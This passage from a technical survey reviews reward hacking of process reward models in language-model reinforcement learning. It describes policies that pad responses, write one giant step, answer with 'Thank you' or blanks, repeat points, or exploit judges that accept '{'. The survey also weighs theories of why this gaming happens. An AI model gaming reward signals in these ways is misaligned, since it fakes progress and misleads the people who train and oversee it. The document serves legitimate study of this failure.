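For the padded response, this gives the four steps credits of 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8, so training encourages the padding and discourages the attempted calculation. If credit is based on the minimum instead, every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score, and later steps get zero. All four steps of the padded response therefore get −0.8.

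PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight before adding them up:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / (exp(−r_1 / T) + … + exp(−r_n / T))

The constant T controls how much the worst step dominates. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the padded response gets a reward of almost exactly −0.8. At T = 1 the reward is −0.20, and as T grows it approaches the plain average, 0.475.

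Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from training. The first three steps only discuss how to solve the problem. Under summation, those steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first wrong step received −1.07. With their weighting at T = 1, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, at −0.32.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds the logarithms of the scorer's probabilities. This stops padding, because every step with a probability below 1 lowers the total, but it also favours short responses. Two sound steps with probabilities of 0.9 each total −0.21, while a single pleasantry with a probability of 0.95 scores −0.05.

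### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scorers

DeepSeek tried step scorers and dropped them. It trained the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) by rewarding correct final answers, programs that passed their tests, and use of the required format. It used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether for steps or for answers. Its stated reasons were that policies learn to game such models in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

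*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's account of the failed attempt. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They concluded that using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. It added the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

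DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, was rewarded only for its answers and format. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This showed that a strong model can improve without step rewards when a program can check its answers. It did not show whether step scorers had failed because of their errors or because of how training used them.

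### PURE: early collapse with sums, later gaming with minima

Cheng and colleagues mainly blame the summation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter step scorer on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human step labels. It reached an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as the scorer trained on human labels in the previous section. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight responses per problem in each round.

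With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

With the minimum, the same model improved steadily for more than 200 steps. Gaming began at step 270, when the share of right answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw gaming in every run that used only the step scorer. The minimum therefore allowed a period of useful training but did not remove the incentive to game. Training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model, but it did not prevent either failure.

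They describe three patterns of gaming. In the first, the policy *discusses the problem without solving it*. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps with headings, such as combining the constant terms and applying known identities, but never calculated a value. This is the same padding as in the earlier example, but without the error at the end. It occurs when step scores are summed and the scorer rates planning well above calculation.

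In the second pattern, the policy writes one enormous step. The training program split responses into steps at blank lines, so a policy could write everything as a single step by leaving them out. The incentive came from a formula that subtracted the other responses' average step reward once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.2 and every response has a total process reward of 0.8. An eight-step response ends up with −0.8, a four-step response with 0 and a one-step response with +0.6. In the published example, a model wrote a full page about a triangle as a single step and got the wrong answer, √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the formula and didn't need better step labels.

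In the third pattern, the policy writes *no real steps*. It answers a mathematics problem with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This was the most common outcome of training on the step scorer alone. The scorer reads from left to right and rates each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A polite opening can be harmless before a good solution, but it gets the same high score when it is the entire response. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure unavoidable with scorers of this design.

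All three patterns exploit something other than mistaken judgments about the mathematics. This is one reason to question whether label errors cause the gaming at all, which is the subject of the next section.

### Adding outcome rewards to a tenth of the problems

An empty response earns no outcome reward, so Cheng and colleagues added a reward of 1 for a correct final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. They used only process rewards for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on the five tests, with the minimum rule applied wherever the step scorer was used.

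| Model | Before training | Process reward only | Outcome reward only | Process reward, plus outcome reward on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Combining process and outcome rewards gave the best results for all three models. On one of the tests, the runs with process rewards reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps needed with outcome rewards alone. Cheng, Li and colleagues report in a post about the work that the combination allowed 500 steps of stable training.

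The size of the benefit is less certain. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the mathematics model with process rewards only, but its five test scores average 48.3%, the same as with outcome rewards only. Nearly all of that model's further gain from mixing the two rewards came from AMC23, a 40-problem test, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Its average on the other four tests rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The other two models gained 2.0 and 3.0 points, spread more evenly across the tests.

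Each score also comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, so the process-only results describe the policies before gaming the step scorer ruined them. The process-only runs also used half the learning rate of the others, so the comparison is less direct.

A small share of outcome rewards might not be a lasting fix. In the earlier example, the sound solution earned 0.8 and the pleasantry 0.95. If solutions like the first are correct 70% of the time, an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems adds an average of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The total of 0.87 is still below 0.95, so a policy that treated all problems alike would earn more from the pleasantry. The actual runs were stable, probably because the real gap between the scores was smaller or because the policies hadn't found the pleasantry within 500 steps.

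Training with the mixture collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. The first warning came only four steps earlier, when some responses with correct answers became long and repetitive. The answer checker accepted these responses, so the outcome reward reinforced the repetition. The step scorer didn't penalise it either, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a lack of such text in its training data.

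They tried treating highly repetitive responses as wrong, using a program that looks for repeated strings. The policy then learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms, which the program missed, and training still collapsed. So a policy can also game outcome rewards when a response can include useless text and still give the right answer. One later attempt to reproduce the benefit of mixing failed, as the next section explains.

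### High scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with rewards based only on step scores. They used two published scorers in separate runs. One, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The other, the 7-billion-parameter scorer that Zhang and colleagues built with consensus filtering, looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

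With the Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. If the score had still measured the chance of success, about four in five solutions would have been correct.

With the other scorer, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is the third pattern from PURE, with a different scorer and training program. The scorer was good by the usual standard, F1 on ProcessBench, where it scored much higher than the one in PURE. But ProcessBench contains real attempts at solutions, so a high F1 doesn't show how a scorer treats a response that attempts nothing.

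A separate test by Tiwari and colleagues may help explain why such a sentence scores high. When they removed the problem statement from ordinary solutions and rescored them, the average score fell by only 0.07 with this scorer and by 0.20 with a larger Skywork scorer. Both scorers' scores seem to depend mostly on the solution's own text and less on whether it answers the question.

The Skywork-trained policy still wrote long solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues asked how much of its higher reward came from style. They reworded its solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. If the policy had gained reward only through better reasoning, the rewording should not have changed the reward.

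| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, so the drop isn't a general effect of rewording. But that comparison used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, while the policy was trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which may be more sensitive to wording.

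Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so much of the remaining 57% probably reflects features that survive rewording, such as a solution's length or the kinds of steps it contains, rather than better reasoning. The 43% is best read as the share that one kind of rewording could remove for one trained policy.

A scorer that passes a fixed set of style tests can still be gamed through style, which matters when choosing one. On ordinary solutions, both scorers seemed almost unaffected by changes in style. During training, the policy still learned stylistic features that raised its score, because it could search among far more ways of writing than the researchers had tried.

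The experiment is weaker evidence of how much gaming reduces accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve very few AIME problems, and with 30 problems in a year's exam, 3–4% accuracy is about one right answer. Even a perfect scorer would have had little sound reasoning to reward. If a policy solves 2% of its attempts, only about 15% of groups of eight responses contain a right answer. Tiwari and colleagues report no run with outcome rewards for comparison, so the difficulty of the problems, as well as gaming, could explain the flat accuracy.

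The difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the rising scores, though, because a reliable scorer would have kept giving low scores to a policy that couldn't solve them. PURE provides the missing evidence about accuracy. Its policies could solve many of their problems but lost that ability when they began gaming the scorer.

### Repeating a point to earn it twice

Gaming also occurs when the process reward comes from a comparison with human-written reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two responses to a request and choose the better response. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. Even strong commercial models wrote flawed critiques in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases they judged correctly.

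Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human critic. Another language model measured the overlap. At first they used recall, the share of the human's points that the critique included. The policy learned to make as many points as possible, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

They then switched to F1, which also accounts for precision, the share of the policy's points that match the human's. In long training runs, the policy began to repeat the same criticisms. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

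Repetition can raise F1 if the judge counts each repeated point separately. Suppose the human names two flaws, and the policy finds one of them but adds an unfounded complaint. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The process reward requires an F1 above 0.5, so the policy gets no process reward. If it states the correct point nine times, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64, and it gets the full process reward without finding anything new.

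The researchers responded by instructing the judge to check first for repeated arguments, which closes one loophole they had already seen. The near-synonyms in PURE suggest that a policy may learn a less obvious version.

Wang and colleagues also gave the process reward only when the final choice was right. Without this condition, progress stalled or reversed late in training. The effect on final accuracy was small: the individual scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4% with the condition and 62.8% without it, although the published average with the condition is 64.8%. A model trained without any process reward averaged 61.6%.

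When some training examples earned a process reward and the others earned only an outcome reward, the model did worse than with outcome rewards throughout. But mixing problems with different rewards helped in PURE, so whether mixing helps seems to depend on the details.

Most of the training data had no human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the process reward for that data. When they kept this model fixed, its accuracy declined as the policy's writing changed, but it stayed high when they updated the model in every round on the policy's latest critiques. The updates needed no new work from people, because the judge could compare each new critique with an existing human one. The full method added 26% to the time per training step for a 7-billion-parameter policy and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek's objection to retraining is partly about the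 extra resources it requires, which were moderate here. But retraining only helps if the labels for the new text are reliable.

### Reducing the process reward to zero

Engineers can stop using the scorer before the policy learns to game it, instead of improving the scorer. Zhao, Cao and Hu tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* in October 2026, using Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model inspects video and sound with software tools over dozens of turns, then submits an edit.

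One language model judged each turn as +1, 0 or −1, and three such judgements were averaged into a process score. A different model, a deterministic program or both scored the finished edit. The training weight for a turn was

outcome weight + λ × process weight

where each part compares the run with other runs on the same task. Zhao and colleagues kept λ at 0.5 in one training run. In another, they kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30:

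λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20) / 10)³

Here u is the number of the update. The cubic curve falls quickly, from 0.5 to 0.36 after one update and 0.06 after five. All training runs lasted 50 updates. The table gives results on 81 tasks from films the model hadn't seen in training. A run counts as cut off if it reached its limit on turns or text.

| Training reward | Overall score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off |
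|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, λ fixed | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and process, λ reduced to zero | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With λ fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model went on inspecting footage and often submitted no edit. On shot selection, its score dropped from 0.657 before training to 0.482, about what it would have earned by selecting every shot.

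The judge's rules may explain this behaviour. A turn that revealed new, relevant information earned +1 and a routine file operation earned 0, so looking at the footage again could earn more than writing the file that completed the task. Each of these scores might be correct, but a policy that keeps inspecting the footage never finishes the task.

Reducing the weight λ to zero prevented most of the decline and kept some of the early benefit. The two runs shared their first 20 updates, so the later difference can't come from different starting points. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward in training averaged 0.394 with the reduced λ and 0.257 with the fixed λ.

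The advantage over outcome rewards alone came mostly from one of four task types. On Fine Cut, which involves sound and transitions and took the original model 87 turns on average, the score was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome rewards alone. On the three shorter types, the averages were almost equal, at 0.568 and 0.559. This fits the earlier point about credit assignment, since the original model's runs on Fine Cut mixed good and bad turns more than its runs on the other types. However, the Fine Cut score came entirely from language-model judges, so part of the gain could reflect biases in their scoring.

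Each result comes from a single training run, and the repeated tests vary only how the finished model samples its responses. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to reduce λ after seeing the fixed-weight run deteriorate. Another task or scorer could need an earlier reduction, and tracking the process reward wouldn't help time it, since that reward was still rising when the edits got worse.

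## Whether label errors cause the gaming

The policies in the previous section raised their scores with pleasantries, repetition and unfinished work. Those runs don't show whether wrong step labels caused this, because few of them varied the labels. Three explanations are possible.

According to the *any-error explanation*, any kind of labeling error makes a scorer unreliable, and the policy finds where the scorer fails. If so, more accurate labels should reduce gaming, whatever kinds of mistakes remain.

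According to the *systematic-error explanation*, only label errors that follow a pattern cause gaming. If so, randomly flipping labels should add little gaming, and the policy should exploit the labeller's particular mistakes.

In the *scorer-and-credit explanation*, gaming comes from how the scorer rates text unlike its training data and from the rule that turns step scores into a reward. If so, a policy should game even a scorer trained on perfect labels. Changing the rule should also change the gaming while the labels stay the same, as happened in PURE when the minimum replaced the sum.

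*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language-model judges, supplies a useful formula. Its model of a judge's score is

score = true reward + bias + noise

and reward hacking is training that raises the average bias. Since a policy can't learn to trigger random noise, the formula counts against the any-error explanation. But it doesn't show where the bias comes from. It could come from the labels or from the way the scorer generalises.

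### Two scorers trained on the same solutions

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues came closest to a direct test in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two step scorers from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions in PRM800K, one with the human step labels and one without.

The researchers trained this label-free scorer using the probabilities that the language model assigned to "+" and "−" marks. For a supposed first error, they put a "+" after each earlier step and a "−" after the error itself. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the marks' probabilities, like the usual loss for step scorers with its sign reversed.

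Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 to three steps. A first error at step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.6 = −0.62, while no error scores −1.71, so step 2 is the better guess. The researchers scored about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train the scorer to pick the error positions with the highest joint score.

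The label-free scorer's judgments often differed from human labels. On PRM800K, it identified the human-marked first error in only 33% of faulty solutions and accepted 65% of error-free ones.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained three Qwen policies on rewards from each scorer, using PURE's training program and minimum rule. They ran each combination of scorer and policy three times, for up to 532 updates.

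Qwen2.5-Math-7B began gaming the human-label scorer within 50 updates but showed no sign of gaming the label-free scorer during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model took several hundred updates to start gaming the human-label scorer and never gamed the label-free one. The general model Qwen2.5-7B gamed both, starting at around update 30 with the human-label scorer and around update 100 with the label-free one.

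The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests. Where gaming occurred, the figure comes from the last checkpoint before it began. A dash means that no usable checkpoint existed or that the researchers reported no result.

| Policy | Outcome reward only | Human-label scorer | Human-label scorer and outcome reward | Label-free scorer | Label-free scorer and outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
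| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | – | 47.2% | 48.6% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | – | – | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 46.5% | 47.3% | 47.2% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the any-error explanation. The human labels surely contain mistakes, but probably no more than the judgements of a scorer that misplaced or missed two thirds of the errors people had marked. Yet policies gamed the human-label scorer sooner and more often.

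### What changed when the labels changed

The two scorers also learned differently, since only the label-free one used reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of the two differences, Gadetsky and colleagues had the label-free scorer label every step in PRM800K. They trained a third scorer on those labels with ordinary supervised training and used it to reward Qwen2.5-7B.

This policy had learned to game the human-label scorer by producing blank or nearly blank responses, but it gamed the third scorer by writing a complete solution as one long step. The researchers conclude that the form of gaming comes mainly from the pattern of the labels, not from the training method.

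The test supports that conclusion for one policy, but it doesn't show that label *errors* caused the gaming. PRM800K contains real attempts at problems, and neither set of labels marked a blank response as correct, so the high score for a blank response must come from how the scorer generalised.

One possible cause is that a scorer given a nearly blank response defaults to a score based on how often opening steps are correct. People accept most opening steps, while the label-free scorer often marks correct steps as wrong, so training on its labels could produce a lower default score. Scoring the same blank responses with all three scorers would test this.

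The change in the form of gaming may also matter in practice, because a one-step solution can do less harm than a blank response. In the published example, the policy's one-step solution reached the right answer.

### Correct scores can reward an unfinished solution

When Qwen2.5-7B gamed the label-free scorer, it wrote one sensible step and stopped. Asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and the scorer gave this response 0.99.

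That step is correct, so its high score isn't a mistake. The problem is that a step label records only whether the step is right, not whether the solution is complete.

A perfect scorer would give 1 to every correct step and 0 to every wrong one. If the reward is the minimum of these scores, a policy that gets every step right in 70% of its full solutions would average 0.7, but it would get 1 by always writing a correct opening step and stopping. Summing the scores removes this incentive but rewards padding the solution with extra correct steps. Perfect labels therefore don't prevent gaming under either rule, which directly supports the scorer-and-credit explanation.

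Random errors can still strengthen the incentive to stop early, even though they have no pattern that the policy could learn. Suppose the scorer now rejects 5% of correct steps at random, and full solutions have eight steps. A correct full solution passes with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the average reward for full solutions falls from 0.70 to about 0.46. The reward for the single step falls only from 1.00 to 0.95, so the advantage of stopping early grows from 0.30 to about 0.49.

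The same arithmetic may explain the third scorer's result, because a policy that writes all its reasoning as one step has one chance of a low score instead of eight.

### Why outcome rewards didn't rescue the runs

In PURE, outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented gaming for 500 updates. When Gadetsky and colleagues followed the same recipe, all three policies still gamed the human-label scorer, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model started doing so earlier with outcome rewards than without them. Qwen2.5-7B also gamed the label-free scorer despite the outcome rewards.

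The size of the rewards may be part of the reason. The human-label scorer gave blank responses a reward of about 0.65. As calculated earlier, outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems add at most 0.1 on average, so full solutions need at least 0.55 from the scorer to match a blank response. A few false alarms could push a solution's minimum step score below that.

The two studies also used different scorers, and Gadetsky and colleagues switched off PURE's optional feature for ordering the training problems. They suggest that a larger weight or share of outcome rewards might help. For now, the benefit of a small share seems to depend on the scorer.

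### Which flaws a policy finds

A scorer can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested what determines which flaws a policy does exploit. The judges were language models that compared final answers with a reference, so the study concerns outcome rewards. But their flaws resemble those of step scorers, since some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

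Before training, the researchers measured how often the policy produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. The product gives the *exposure*:

exposure = responses per update × share with the pattern × share the judge accepts

With 256 responses per update, a pattern that appears in 3% of them and that the judge misses 60% of the time produces about 4.6 undeserved rewards per update.

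In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern. In each of those 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six. No policy learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

The judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers was also exploited more often. Extra training for checking answers raised this judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted "{" from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one. Training on ordinary answers had evidently improved the judge on ordinary answers and made it worse on text that hardly resembles an answer.

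Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. If a junk response is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, it gets a training weight of about +2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets about +0.5. A policy that rarely solves a problem correctly therefore learns much more from each undeserved reward.

Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns to the policy's earlier training data because only 19 of 174,760 natural responses contained any of them. In runs without this step, the policy didn't exploit any flaws within 300 updates. The study therefore explains which flaw a policy exploits first, but it doesn't show how often gaming starts when the patterns haven't been added.

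The claim that any label error can cause gaming is easier to defend if it is limited to errors that the policy can reach and that earn enough reward to be worth repeating. Such an error matters even if it adds almost nothing to the overall error rate.

### Learning what the labeller will say

A theoretical argument for the systematic-error explanation predates these experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part predicts what a camera will show, and another, the *reporter*, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by watching the video and labelling the answers.

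Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the room, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator says the diamond is gone and the simulator says it is still there.

If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies those mistakes. If they make none, the two reporters fit the labels equally well, so the labels don't determine which one training produces.

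The argument carries over to step scorers. A scorer could learn whether a step is correct or whether the labeller would accept it. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong in a way that the scorer can predict from the text. A scorer that tracks only the truth has an average loss of at least

−0.98 log 0.98 − 0.02 log 0.02 ≈ 0.098

per label, while one that predicts the labeller can get close to zero. Over 100,000 labels the difference comes to about 9,800, so even rare mistakes can push training strongly towards predicting the labeller.

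If the same 2% of mistakes are random, predicting the labeller gives no such advantage on new steps, and both scorers have a loss of at least 0.098. The claim that any mistake favours the simulator therefore holds only for mistakes it can predict, which supports the systematic-error explanation. The tie under perfect labels supports the scorer-and-credit explanation, because accurate labels do not determine how the scorer will treat unfamiliar text.

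Christiano and colleagues focused on the case where the training data contains no mistakes. They thought people could make errors rare enough to keep them out of the training set, and that the problem would still be hard. They considered extra training objectives that might favour the translator, such as a penalty on computing time, and found ways each could fail. A later proposal would reward reporters whose answers vary more, but Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator randomises its answers among possibilities that fit the video.

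A model could learn to predict the labeller, but the argument doesn't establish that ordinary training usually produces such a model. If it does, the danger comes when a policy is trained against the scorer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it.

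### Whether students copy a weak supervisor's mistakes

*Weak-to-strong training* provides evidence about what models do with wrong labels in practice. Researchers train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the supervisor. If the student learned only to predict the supervisor's labels, it would be no more accurate than the supervisor.

Student models often outperform the weaker supervisors whose labels they are trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. But it warns that this may not continue, because a small model's mistakes may be hard for a student to imitate, whereas a highly capable model could be very good at imitating people. If two students are equally good at the task, the one that is better at imitating the labels should benefit less from weak supervision.

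The amount of data also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained a small student network on labels from a weaker supervisor network. With 75 labels, the student fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and was about as accurate as the supervisor on new examples. With 2,000, it was more accurate than the supervisor. In a third experiment, the student was almost perfectly accurate but matched the training labels only about as often as the supervisor was right, so it had learned the task without copying the errors.

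Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a precise account for students that learn linearly from fixed features. In the simplest case, the student's squared error is

limit of the features + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student filters out the part of the supervisor's error that it can't represent. Suppose the student's features alone give it an error of 2, and the supervisor's error is 5. If the student can represent 1 of those 5 units, its total error is 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent 4, its total error is 6, which is higher than the supervisor's, even though the supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

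The formula also shows why a more capable student can be at greater risk. If the student can represent everything, the limit falls to zero, but the student inherits all of the supervisor's error. A forum post titled *weak to strong generalization* also argues, informally, that a strong enough student will eventually learn a weak teacher's errors. Neither argument shows how soon that happens in large language models, which don't learn linearly.

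*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that a student can become less accurate than its supervisor when the training examples differ from those the supervisor learned from. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, by Osooli, Batool and colleagues, studies a related failure, in which the student becomes confidently wrong where the supervisor has blind spots. Reinforcement learning itself shifts the training examples, because the policy's solutions become less like the ones people labelled.

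*SIMIT* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether label errors line up with a model's own. Let L be 1 when a label is wrong and M be 1 when the model is wrong. The measure is

δ = Cov(L, M) / Var(M)

For yes-or-no quantities, δ is the label error rate where the model is wrong minus the label error rate where it is right. If those rates are 30% and 10%, δ is 0.2. Label errors unrelated to the input give a δ of zero. Label errors that coincide with the model's own errors give a positive δ and reinforce the model's errors, as the active wrong labels did in the earlier answer-label experiments.

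These studies suggest that students copy mistakes that they can predict and have the capacity to represent, and partly ignore others. This fits the systematic-error explanation of what a *scorer* learns. The studies don't test gaming, because the students learn from fixed labels and have no reward to maximise.

### Random and systematic errors at known rates

Deliberately adding errors to the reward is the clearest way to tell the explanations apart. Egashira and colleagues did this with rewards for final answers to arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of test problems each trained model solved on the first attempt.

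| Errors in the answer checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

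Randomly accepting half the wrong answers lowered performance by three to six percentage points. Accepting answers because they contained a particular word lowered it far more, and the result depended on what else the models wrote along with that word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code with made-up output.

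The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models performed. The checker made fewer errors when it accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer than when it accepted both, but the models ended up worse. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push a model steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

A pattern in the errors isn't enough to cause harm, though. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had no flaw. When the word worked only half the time, models didn't exploit it. Natural errors can be harmless for similar reasons. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies existing mistakes in a set of programming tests already in use, rather than planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that training against such leaky tests raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly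 changed accuracy on new problems. The share of undeserved rewards didn't grow over 800 updates.

For answer rewards, the evidence favours a narrow version of the systematic-error explanation, in which errors cause gaming when the policy can trigger them and earn more reward by doing so. The question is still open for step rewards, because no published experiment seems to have flipped them at known rates and compared random with systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues wrote their errors directly into the checker, so their results don't show how wrong labels would affect a learned scorer.

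### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment needs problems where a program can check every step, such as the generated word problems used earlier to test invalid traces. The true step labels are then known, and researchers can corrupt them in four ways:

- *No errors.*
- *Random errors.* The labeller accepts 10% of wrong steps by chance.
- *Errors tied to a phrase.* The labeller accepts every wrong step that contains a phrase found in 10% of the starting policy's wrong steps.
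- *Errors tied to problems.* The labeller accepts every wrong step in certain problems, which together contain 10% of the wrong steps.

The last three labellers start with the same error rate, so any later difference between them must come from the structure of their errors. The policy can learn to write the phrase but has no control over which problems it gets.

| Step labels | Any-error | Systematic-error | Scorer-and-credit |
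|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | No gaming | No gaming | Gaming |
| Random errors | Gaming | Little or none | About the same as with no errors |
| Errors tied to a phrase | About the same as with random errors | Gaming that uses the phrase | About the same as with no errors |
| Errors tied to problems | About the same as with random errors | Little, because the policy can't trigger them | About the same as with no errors |

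For each set of labels, half of the runs should use the program's labels directly as rewards, and the other half should use scores from a step scorer trained on those labels. Researchers should run every combination with both summed and minimum rewards, because the earlier arithmetic shows that either rule can reward the wrong behaviour.

That makes 16 combinations, or 48 runs if each is run three times. Lyu and colleagues completed 46 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, so a university group could afford the experiment. During training, the researchers would track the reward, the share of steps that are actually correct, and the share of problems solved.

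The runs with no label errors would be the most informative. If policies game a scorer trained on perfect labels but don't game the labels when rewarded on them directly, the cause is how the scorer generalises. If they also game the labels, the cause is the rule that combines the steps, and better labelling can't fix it.

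## Using a few trusted labels to check a training run

In most training runs, no program can check every step, but people can check a few hundred solutions. Those trusted labels can show whether a rising step reward reflects better reasoning, though how much they show depends on which solutions people check.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a scorer passes 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so it is 90% accurate on any mix of the two. If 20% of the policy's solutions are right, the share of passed solutions that are right is

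(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

On harder problems, where only 2% of solutions are right, the same formula shows that about 16% of the solutions the scorer passes are right. The scorer is still 90% accurate, but most of the solutions that training reinforces are wrong.

Training can also change the scorer's error rates. If 20% of the policy's solutions are right, but it learns a style that gets half of its wrong solutions passed, only 31% of the passed solutions are right. Testing the scorer's accuracy on older solutions wouldn't detect this.

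*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proves a related limit for best-of-N. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and a the share of wrong ones that the scorer accepts. If the scorer accepts every correct solution, the chance of picking a correct one approaches p / (p + (1 − p)a) as N grows, but can't exceed it. If the scorer rejects some correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones, more samples make up for the mistakes. Real scorers tend to make the more harmful error, which is accepting wrong work. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones.

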